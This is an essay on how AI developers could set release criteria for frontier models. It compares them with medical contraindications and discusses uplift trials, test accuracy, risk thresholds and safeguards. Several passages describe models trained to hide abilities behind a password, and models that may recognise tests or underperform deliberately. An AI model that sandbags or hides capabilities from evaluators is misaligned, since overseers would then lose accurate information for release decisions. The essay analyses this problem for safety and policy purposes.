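The objection also depends on a patient's history being reliable, but allergy records suggest otherwise. About one in ten people in the US has a penicillin allergy on record. When specialists test these people, roughly nine in ten can take the drug safely. Some had a rash from a virus as children, some had a side effect such as nausea, and others have lost an allergy they once had.

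The error is even greater among people whose histories suggest a low risk. In the 2023 PALACE trial, doctors gave oral penicillin to adults with such histories, either straight away or after a skin test. Of the 377 patients in the analysis, two had an allergic reaction, one in each group.

A false allergy record also does harm, because patients may receive antibiotics that work less well or encourage resistant bacteria. But doctors can test the record directly in an afternoon by giving a supervised dose and watching for a reaction. The important difference between a patient's history and a model's test results may be that the history is much easier to check.

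### Does the test measure the ability?

To validate an AI release criterion, a developer needs to know both whether the test measures the ability in question and whether that ability leads to harm. A test could measure virology knowledge perfectly and still be a poor guide to the danger if something other than a lack of knowledge stops people from making viruses.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often have measurement problems. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks' creators had not clearly defined what they meant to measure, and only 16% had used statistical tests to compare models. Most of the benchmarks did not cover dangerous capabilities, so the findings apply only loosely to release decisions. But a developer who sets a threshold on a benchmark score should at least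 know how much of a difference between two models' scores could be due to chance.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that widely used biology benchmarks test factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer. Experts wrote many of the questions in technical language. People still treat a model's scores as a sign of how much it could help a novice, who may not know what to ask or be able to spot a wrong answer.

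A test can also miss an ability the model has. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, which can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Better prompts recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only further training recovered it in the models that hid it best. A developer who relied on prompts alone would have concluded that those models could not do the task.

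Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform deliberately, which makes a low score harder to trust.

### Does the ability predict harm?

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. Uplift trials come closest to such a test, because researchers can substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills.

Language models help novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, some with language models and others with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one, or about three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

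The gain depended on the task. In one coding exercise, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. On a long-form virology test, the two groups' scores were statistically similar, at 0.534 with a model and 0.582 without. This weakens the case for using the overall figure as a measure of danger, since a long virology task presumably has more in common with a real project than a short question does.

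Hong and colleagues tested the question in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked independently on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

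The researchers made the trial fairly demanding. They told participants what to achieve but gave them no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers were less likely to hide an effect. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached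 it among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could have been anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. Participants with AI models also got further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate than participants without them on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

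Several factors likely explain the gap between this result and the computer-based one. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and many of the skills were physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have closed the gap.

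The two studies had different participants and tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. They still suggest that a large gain on questions and code can shrink to a small or uncertain one in laboratory work. A threshold based only on computer tests might therefore forbid a release because of an ability that adds little to the real danger.

Treating the laboratory trial as proof of safety would be just as risky. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants could work only during the sessions, while a determined group could take longer, practise more and recruit someone with experience. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

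### What a test result is worth

Doctors describe a test's accuracy with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To interpret a result, a doctor also needs the prior, the probability, before the test, that the patient has the condition.

The same calculation works for a model. Suppose that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that an evaluation has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not, and the results would be as follows:

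| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 180 | 90 of 270, or 33% |
| Negative | 10 | 720 | 10 of 730, or 1.4% |

As a formula, the chance of danger after a positive result is

(prior × sensitivity) ÷ [(prior × sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − specificity)]

which here is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%.

Two out of three positive results would be false alarms, even though the test sounds accurate, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. An absolute criterion based on this test alone would mostly block safe models. That could still be the right policy if the possible harm were great enough, but the developer should know that it was making that trade. (A penicillin allergy label does worse, since only about one in ten is correct, and doctors still act on it until they have tested the patient.)

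The 1.4% chance that a model with a negative result is dangerous looks reassuring. Suppose, though, that poor elicitation reduces the sensitivity to 50%. The evaluation then misses 50 dangerous models instead of 10, and the chance rises to 50 in 770, or 6.5%, which is nearly five times as high. The developer could not tell from the test result that anything had changed.

A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two tests with the original accuracy were independent, a second positive result would raise the chance of danger from 33% to 69%. But two question sets with the same blind spot would tend to give the same wrong results, and a model that was badly prompted on one would probably be badly prompted on the other.

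The laboratory trial is a real example of low sensitivity. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. So few people in either group succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that the models doubled the odds and a 90% chance that they made no difference. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false positive, its failure to find a significant difference should have lowered that 10% only to about 7%.

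### Why developers can't fill in the figures

To measure a test's sensitivity, a developer would need a group of models that some other method had shown to be dangerous. Allergy specialists can confirm an allergy by giving the patient the drug under supervision and watching for a reaction. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be to see whether people used the model to cause an outbreak.

Specificity is no easier to estimate, because a model that has been public for a year without causing a disaster may lack the dangerous capability, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable of misusing it may have tried. The available record is also selective, like the record of stroke patients on anticoagulants, because the public sees only the models that developers judged safe enough to release.

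There is also no good source for the prior. A hospital can count how many of its patients have a condition, but there are few frontier models, and each may be considerably more capable than the last, so the share of dangerous models among last year's releases could be a poor guide to this year's. Even a careful study can be out of date when it ends. Anthropic (2026) supported a wet-lab trial of its own models' risks and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished, which is one reason it speaks of a "zone of ambiguity".

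Developers can still measure parts of the problem. If they train a model to hide a known ability, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, they can count how often their own evaluators find it. This measures the sensitivity of their elicitation, although a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one whose ability nobody has noticed. In uplift trials, researchers can record how far each participant gets, as Hong and colleagues did, so they learn something even when almost all participants fail to finish.

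Direct checks are most feasible in cybersecurity. A developer can build a copy of a company's network, let the model attack it and see whether the model can break in. The copy may lack the staff who would notice an attack and respond, but the test is otherwise very close to a real attack. A criterion based on such a test would have better evidence behind it than one based on a biology questionnaire, and arguably better than some of the absolute contraindications for stroke treatment.

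## Choosing the criteria that forbid release on their own

Under the FDA's scheme, a contraindication requires good evidence of danger and a harm that outweighs the most any patient could gain. A developer can apply the second requirement to a model with a short calculation. On the assumptions below, a criterion can forbid release on its own if releasing a model that triggers it would add more than about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Few capabilities clearly meet that test by themselves. Missing safeguards, poorly protected weights and skipped tests are better candidates, partly because outsiders can check for them.

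### The break-even probability

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if no catastrophe follows and a loss L if one does. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that the release adds, over the same period as the benefit, and count not releasing as zero. The expected value of release is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Release pays when this is above zero, which means when B is greater than p × (B + L). Dividing by B + L gives the condition

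p < B ÷ (B + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, and it depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, it is about 0.01%.

Nobody knows the true ratio, but the calculation needs only a range. Suppose that reasonable people all put the loss somewhere between 100 and 10,000 times the benefit. Their disagreement then matters for some findings and makes no difference to others:

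| Added probability of catastrophe | Who would release | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1%, for example 5% | Nobody in the range | Absolute |
| From 0.01% to 1%, for example 0.5% | People who put the loss below about 200 times the benefit | Relative |
| Below 0.01% | Everybody in the range | No objection |

At 5%, release would be worthwhile only to someone who thought the loss was less than 19 times the benefit, and by assumption no reasonable person thinks that. The upper cut-off therefore corresponds to the FDA's "any patient", because it uses the reasonable valuation most favourable to release.

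Doctors have an equivalent calculation. Pauker and Kassirer's model, which *The threshold model revisited* describes, gives the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes this threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment to people who have the disease and H is the net harm to people who don't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat on a fairly weak suspicion because it can kill quickly, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. Releasing a frontier model is more like the chemotherapy. With L in place of H, the formula gives a required confidence of between 99% and 99.99% that the release will not cause a catastrophe.

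Engineers also use two cut-offs with a zone of judgement between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

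### From a test result to a probability

An evaluation produces a score or a success rate, which someone has to convert into a probability of catastrophe. A few researchers have tried to do this for biological weapons.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is just large enough for the absolute tier.

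*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase of 0.85 percentage points is just inside the relative tier. The study equates it to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion, which implies a loss of roughly $12 trillion per epidemic. On these figures, release would be worthwhile if its benefits exceeded about $100 billion a year.

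Neither estimate is precise enough to place the risk reliably on one side of the line, and neither is for a single company's model. They also show that reaching the absolute tier takes a large uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the starting risk is 0.3% a year, a doubling adds 0.3 percentage points, well within the relative tier. The estimated uplift in the original trial was about 1.4 times.

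Medians can also mislead, because the break-even calculation requires an average. If three experts put the added risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.8%. A developer that weights the three estimates equally should treat the finding as an absolute contraindication, even though two of the experts would have put it in the relative tier.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release directly. They recommend that developers use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. The two-tier test can work in much the same way. The developer would estimate probabilities when it wrote its list of criteria, with time to consult outsiders. On the day of a release, it would only have to check whether the model met any of the criteria.

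### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a catastrophe as one event with one fixed loss, but harms vary in size. A fuller version would multiply each harm's probability by its loss and compare the total with the benefit. By that measure, a model that made thousands of small frauds easier could be as harmful as one with a slight chance of starting an epidemic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first safety frameworks and now works at Anthropic, discusses this limit in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place. Karnofsky thinks such promises suit discrete catastrophes that a developer can prevent. Risks that build up through many smaller incidents, which he thinks may call for watching and reacting instead, belong in the relative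 tier.

The formula also compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, when the real alternative is usually a later and safer release. Suppose that a model will be useful for a year, and that the developer could repair its safeguards in six weeks. Waiting costs about 12% of the benefit. Someone whose break-even for outright release is 1% should therefore wait if the repair would remove more than about 0.1 percentage points of risk. A criterion that a developer can satisfy within weeks deserves a much lower cut-off than one that would keep a model off the market for good. (A delay can cost more than the lost weeks, for instance if defenders needed the model to fix their software.)

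The hardest gap to fill is the ratio of benefit to risk. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation to decide how much benefit should justify a risk to life, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Other industries also set far stricter limits than the cut-offs used here. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, they accept annual probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a limit of 1 in 10 million in a hypothetical example, which is 100,000 times lower than 1%.

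Someone who gives great weight to future generations could also judge the loss from human extinction to be far more than 10,000 times any benefit. The range of 100 to 10,000 is therefore a value judgement, and developers have an interest in where its limits are set. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. This seems right, because most of the people who would bear the loss have no say in a company's decision.

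### Why the cut-off can't be zero

Forbidding release over any nonzero chance of catastrophe would amount to treating the loss as infinite, which makes the break-even probability zero.

No model could pass a rule that forbids release over any chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but Karnofsky made a similar point in the Carnegie Endowment paper, where he doubted that anyone could ever completely rule out that a given model had a dangerous capability. A zero-tolerance rule would therefore forbid harmless models along with dangerous ones, so it would not help distinguish them. The rule could even contradict itself. Withholding a model that finds software flaws also carries some chance of disaster, because an attacker might find the same flaws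 first.

A cut-off of 0.01% avoids this by treating smaller probabilities as no objection, but small risks add up. A hundred releases that each add 0.009% would together add about 0.9%, although none would even reach the relative tier. A developer could also split one threat into a dozen narrower ones and find each negligible.

One possible remedy is to limit the combined risk, as US regulators do for rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues explain that regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast, but replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer could likewise add up the risk from every threat and set a limit on the total for all its releases in a year.

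### Before and after safeguards

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds express neither directly. The p in the break-even formula is the residual risk of the release the developer actually plans, with the safeguards it will use.

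The level of risk before safeguards still matters, because it determines how good the safeguards have to be. If the starting level is the 1.2-point increase from the expert forecasts, safeguards that prevented a sixth of that risk would bring it down to 1.0, the edge of the absolute tier. They would have to prevent more than 99% of it to reach the point of no objection. Moderately good safeguards would therefore be enough to lift the prohibition in this case, but the developer would still have to justify the release by weighing the remaining risk.

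Two models can also have the same residual risk for different reasons. One may be incapable of much harm, while the other may be very dangerous but well guarded. If someone found a new way around the second model's safeguards or stole its weights, the full danger could suddenly return. A developer should record the risk both before and after safeguards, and use the level before safeguards to decide which protections and tests to require.

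### The case for fixed bars

A developer could do without fixed bars and repeat the whole calculation for each release. The main argument against this is that the developer would be judging its own finished product, after spending heavily on it and with customers waiting. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. Setting a bar beforehand at least removes the opportunity to do so.

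With fixed bars, a company also knows what to build and by when. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protections against the most severe risks may take considerable time and resources to put in place. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an example from Anthropic, where making models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) required work from many teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have become as good at this without something very much like its old policy, which made the goal official.

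Outsiders benefit too, because they can check a decision against a rule they read beforehand. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) call for thresholds of intolerable risk that governments, academics and civil society help to set. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the only judges of safety. They also want margins of safety, so a threshold takes effect before the danger is certain. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

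People who disagree about the danger may still agree on a conditional rule. In his 2024 paper, Karnofsky argued that under such a rule, those who expected dangerous capabilities soon would get real protections, while those who expected them late or never would face little more than some testing.

### The case against

Capabilities are a poor proxy for risk, because risk also depends on how often people try to misuse them. Karnofsky's example of a threshold is a model that could advise a novice with perhaps $50,000 and six months well enough to give them, say, a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Suppose such novices would otherwise always fail. If one tries every ten years, the model adds about one percentage point of risk a year, which is the boundary of the absolute tier, but if one tries every century, it adds about 0.1 points. No test of the model could show how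 often they will try.

It helps if developers estimate the number of attackers when they set the threshold. But governments probably know more about attackers than AI companies do, which is another reason for governments to take part.

A fixed bar also puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed it. By 2026, Karnofsky had become much more sceptical of rigid commitments. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also warns that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may try to meet its letter and ignore its purpose.

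One remedy, suggested by Koessler and colleagues, is to use outside assessors and divide an estimate into steps, so that people who want a particular answer don't control it. For a biological attack, different people would judge how much a model helps with planning the attack and with obtaining, growing, preparing and releasing the agent, so none of them could easily bias the total.

Abandoning the fixed bar would not remove the pressure to shade findings either. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but used the exception for competitors' behaviour. The company would then have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, so it would have been tempted to shade that comparison instead of a capability finding.

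Karnofsky gives the most weight to the objection that a cautious developer bears the disadvantages of its caution alone. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The disadvantages could also be severe, because protecting model weights against the best-resourced governments might require a pause of years. He cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of such security is not currently possible. He concludes that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

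Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and on balance they prefer honesty about it to a promise the company would not keep. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They believe a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a published report admitting to a high risk would not cause the same reaction.

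A short delay may cost less than the objection assumes. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to public release, with limits on use by employees. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly in a company's first month on the stock exchange, and investors might react differently to a two-year pause.

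It is better for absolute criteria to bind every developer. According to CyberScoop, one option Amodei proposes is to block the training and deployment of new models until developers have built matching safeguards. If that became law, it would be an absolute criterion for the whole industry.

Until then, a developer may argue that its own restraint is useless because a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. The break-even formula allows for this argument, because p is only the probability that the release adds. But Koessler and colleagues warn about counting releases that competitors have yet to make. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to. A developer that wants its bars to constrain its decisions should compare its model only with those already available.

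### Five candidates

In the table below, a "dangerous capability" is one that would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point if the developer released the model without safeguards.

| Candidate | Tier | What an outsider would check |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability, whatever the safeguards | Relative, if the model stays on the developer's servers | Evaluation results |
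| A dangerous capability without adequate safeguards | Absolute | Which safeguards are running, and how they fared under attack |
| A dangerous capability with poorly protected weights | Absolute | A security audit |
| Required tests not run | Absolute | Test records |
| Downloadable weights for a model with a dangerous capability | Absolute | The form of release and the evaluation results |

A capability level should not forbid release on its own because it is too weak a guide to residual risk. A model that can break into well-defended networks might be disastrous if released to everyone, but valuable if released only to the people defending those networks. An absolute criterion based on the capability alone would forbid both releases.

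Adding "without adequate safeguards" solves this, because the criterion then describes a situation in which even the person most optimistic about the benefits should refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they bring the added risk below one percentage point. The criterion no longer applies once they do, but a temporary contraindication can still be absolute. Pregnancy, for example, rules out isotretinoin for as long as it lasts.

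Poorly protected weights are an absolute contraindication because a thief can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky's 2024 example requires the weights to be stored so that a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Naming the attacker matters because requiring protection against every government would currently forbid all such models. The criterion also has to apply before release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model. In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot meet the standard should not even store the model.

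Skipping a required test is enough to forbid release, even though it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm it can prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an untested model has a capability that would add five points of risk. The average added risk is 0.5 points, which some people would accept. But if six weeks of testing would catch nine in ten such models, it would remove about 0.45 points, and a six-week delay is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.1. The same reasoning supports the iPLEDGE requirement that patients who could become pregnant take pregnancy tests, however unlikely a pregnancy seems.

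Models with downloadable weights are the exception to the rule about capability levels. Anyone can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, so their residual risk is close to their risk before safeguards, and a dangerous capability is enough to forbid release. In his 2024 paper, Karnofsky saw a case for this prohibition but left the question open because publishing weights can bring especially large benefits. Those benefits could justify releasing a model in the relative tier. Above one percentage point, they could justify release only if they were larger than the assumed range allows, and anyone who believes they are should argue for a different range before the model exists.

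### Why safeguards are easier to check than capabilities

Failed attempts to elicit a capability can't prove that a model lacks it, because better elicitation might still reveal it. An inspector with access to the company's systems can, however, establish facts about the present, such as whether a classifier screens every conversation about pathogens, who has access to the model and whether a test took place.

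Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example of a checkable goal. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them, by 1 January 2027. It said that a report comparing the two sets of findings would determine whether it had met the goal. It then built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. An outsider could repeat the comparison if given both sets of findings, but otherwise the public has to trust Anthropic's assessment of itself. Williams and Freund see this weakness in the roadmap as a whole.

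The advantage is smaller when the question is whether safeguards are good enough. Saying that they are is again a claim that something does not exist, in this case a way around them, but one successful attack can disprove it. Attackers can also work on the finished system directly, without having to guess how a novice would use it in a laboratory. A developer can make the criterion easier to check by replacing "adequate" with conditions such as a minimum number of hours of expert attack, a maximum number of successful jailbreaks and a time limit for fixing each one. These conditions will be imperfect, and a company could do only enough to meet them, so someone has to raise them as attackers improve.

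Anthropic has already applied a bar of this kind. According to CyberScoop, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. An outsider would need to know the standard and see the classifiers' results to check such a decision. Anthropic has since embedded evaluators in the company, including METR and SecureBio, and their access could make such a check possible.

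## Deciding when tests can neither show nor exclude a dangerous capability

Most absolute criteria apply only to a model with a dangerous capability, and developers often cannot tell whether a model has one. When test results are unclear, the release decision depends on how the criterion is worded. A criterion that applies only when tests have shown the capability allows release, while one that applies whenever the developer cannot exclude the capability forbids it.

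A ban that applies only when tests show a dangerous capability may never take effect, while one that applies whenever tests cannot exclude it may soon cover every new model. A better rule would require safeguards when results are unclear, and forbid release only if those safeguards are missing or inadequate. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to unclear results by adding safeguards.

### What each error costs

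A criterion that requires proof of a dangerous capability will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model, which could lead to a catastrophe. If doubt is enough to withhold a model, harmless models will sometimes be held back, and people will lose their benefits. That loss is harder to notice because nobody sees what a withheld model would have achieved.

The break-even calculation shows how much doubt is enough to justify refusing release. If q is the probability that the model has the capability, and h is the risk of catastrophe that release would add if the model had it, then the expected added risk is q × h. Someone who puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 times the benefit of release should refuse once the expected added risk exceeds about one percentage point. If h is five percentage points, they should refuse when q is above 20%.

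Responses that sacrifice less of the model's benefit are worthwhile at much lower probabilities. The table keeps h at five points and assumes that safeguards would reduce the benefit by 2%.

| Response | Share of the benefit lost | Risk it must remove to be worthwhile | Probability of the capability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 100% | 1 point | 20% |
| Delay by six weeks | 12% | 0.12 points | 2.4% |
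| Add safeguards | 2% | 0.02 points | 0.4% |

These figures assume that each response would remove all of the risk, which favors the delay and the safeguards. If the safeguards removed only half of it, they would be worthwhile at 0.8% or above.

"Cannot exclude" is therefore a reasonable standard for adding safeguards but usually too strict for a ban. "Shown", if it means something like 95% confidence, is too lax for all three responses. The right standard also depends on how much harm the capability would add. If it would add 50 points of risk, a 2% chance that the model has it would justify never releasing the model.

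The burden of proof also affects whether a developer has reason to improve its tests. If only a demonstrated dangerous capability blocks release, a company with weak tests is free to release and has little reason to improve them. A rule that blocks release whenever tests cannot exclude the capability gives the company a reason to build good tests, as long as those tests could meet the standard. No test can strictly exclude a capability, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its evaluations as only a lower bound on what a model can do. The rule therefore has to define "exclude" as something achievable, such as bringing the probability below a stated figure.

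### When a patient's history is missing

Doctors face a similar problem with a stroke patient who is unconscious or cannot speak. Alteplase may be too risky if the patient has recently taken an anticoagulant, but the patient loses more brain tissue with every minute doctors spend finding out.

Under the US guideline, doctors should go ahead with treatment when some kinds of information are missing. Prabhakaran and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat without waiting for blood tests of clotting, unless there is reason to suspect an abnormal result. They give similar advice about microbleeds, tiny bleeds in the brain that are visible on an MRI scan. Having more than ten may make a serious bleed more likely, but only 0.6% to 2.7% of patients have that many, so a scan is worth doing only if it delays treatment by no more than ten minutes. If an earlier scan has already shown more than ten,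 they consider the benefit of treatment uncertain. Two patients with identical brains could therefore be treated differently because only one had a scan years ago. That is reasonable, since the scan raises the probability that the patient has more than ten microbleeds from about 2% to near certainty.

Brunser, Mansilla and colleagues (2026), in *Unexpected coagulopathy in thrombolyzed stroke*, studied a hospital in Santiago, Chile, that gives stroke patients clot-dissolving drugs without waiting for clotting results. Of 480 patients treated between 2016 and 2025, nine (1.9%) turned out to have an abnormal result. Four of the nine had a known blood condition or were taking an anticoagulant, but nobody had mentioned it, even when staff asked directly.

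None of the nine patients with abnormal results had a serious brain bleed, but this is weak evidence that treating them was safe. The rate among patients with normal results was 4.3%. Even if the true rate for patients with abnormal results were three times as high, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no bleeds among nine patients. The case for treating without the results depends mainly on how rare the abnormality is. It also depends on taking a history where one is available. The hospital had already turned away 58 people because of known anticoagulant use or low platelets.

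For the newer anticoagulants, the usual advice has been the opposite. *Viscoelastic Point-of-Care Testing (ClotPro®) to Guide Intravenous Thrombolysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke* describes guidelines that withhold treatment for 48 hours after a dose unless doctors can reasonably exclude an effect on clotting or reverse it. One reason may be the higher prior probability. *Acute ischemic stroke and measurement of apixaban and rivaroxaban* reports that as many as 20% of stroke patients take one of these drugs, about ten times the rate of abnormal results in Santiago. Tests are also less helpful here, because routine clotting tests are unreliable for these drugs, while the specific blood test takes about an hour and many hospitals don't have it, as *Rapid measurement of direct oral anticoagulants for clinical decision-making* (Ronchetto, Connors and colleagues, 2026) explains.

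Relying on the history leads to errors in both directions. *Challenges of Acute Ischemic Stroke Treatment in Orally Anticoagulated Patients via Telemedicine* covers 63 stroke patients who had been prescribed anticoagulants. In five (8%), the history was uncertain on arrival, and doctors only later discovered a dose within the previous 48 hours. Of the eight patients whose blood was eventually tested for a newer anticoagulant, two had so little of it that surgeons would generally have been willing to operate urgently.

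The caution about thrombolysis after recent anticoagulant use may be excessive. *Intravenous thrombolysis in acute ischemic stroke after recent direct oral anticoagulant intake* attributes it largely to expert consensus and very low-certainty evidence rather than direct proof of harm. In 2026 the US guideline made recent use a relative contraindication. Prabhakaran and colleagues still list it as an open question whether treatment does more good than harm when a hospital cannot measure the anticoagulant. If the patient is unconscious and there is no relative to ask, the doctor has to judge how likely recent use is and weigh that against the danger of the stroke.

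According to *Analysis of hemorrhagic transformation and intracerebral hemorrhage under combination therapy with alteplase*, US guidance allows doctors to start alteplase before the clotting results arrive if the patient has not recently taken an anticoagulant, and tells them to stop if the results are too abnormal. They can stop because alteplase takes an hour to infuse. Tenecteplase, a newer alternative, is given as a single injection within seconds, so doctors cannot stop it partway. Hosting a model on the developer's servers is more like the infusion, because the developer can withdraw access if later tests reveal a dangerous capability. Releasing downloadable weights is more like the injection, since the developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

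### Precaution in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached its threshold for helping novices with weapons of mass destruction. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 protections for any model that had. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic "could not rule out" the need for the protections, so it released the model with them in place.

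Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew how capable the model would be. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it expected future models to come near the threshold, and it wanted to have the protections ready and start improving them. Anthropic could still conclude from its tests that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was well short of the threshold and that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections.

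The classifiers added as a precaution block some legitimate requests and require extra computing power, though Anthropic expected the increase to be moderate. Anthropic limited the disruption by at first aiming the classifiers only at biological weapons and by exempting some vetted organisations. It also kept open the option of returning to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed they were enough.

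OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The results were mixed:

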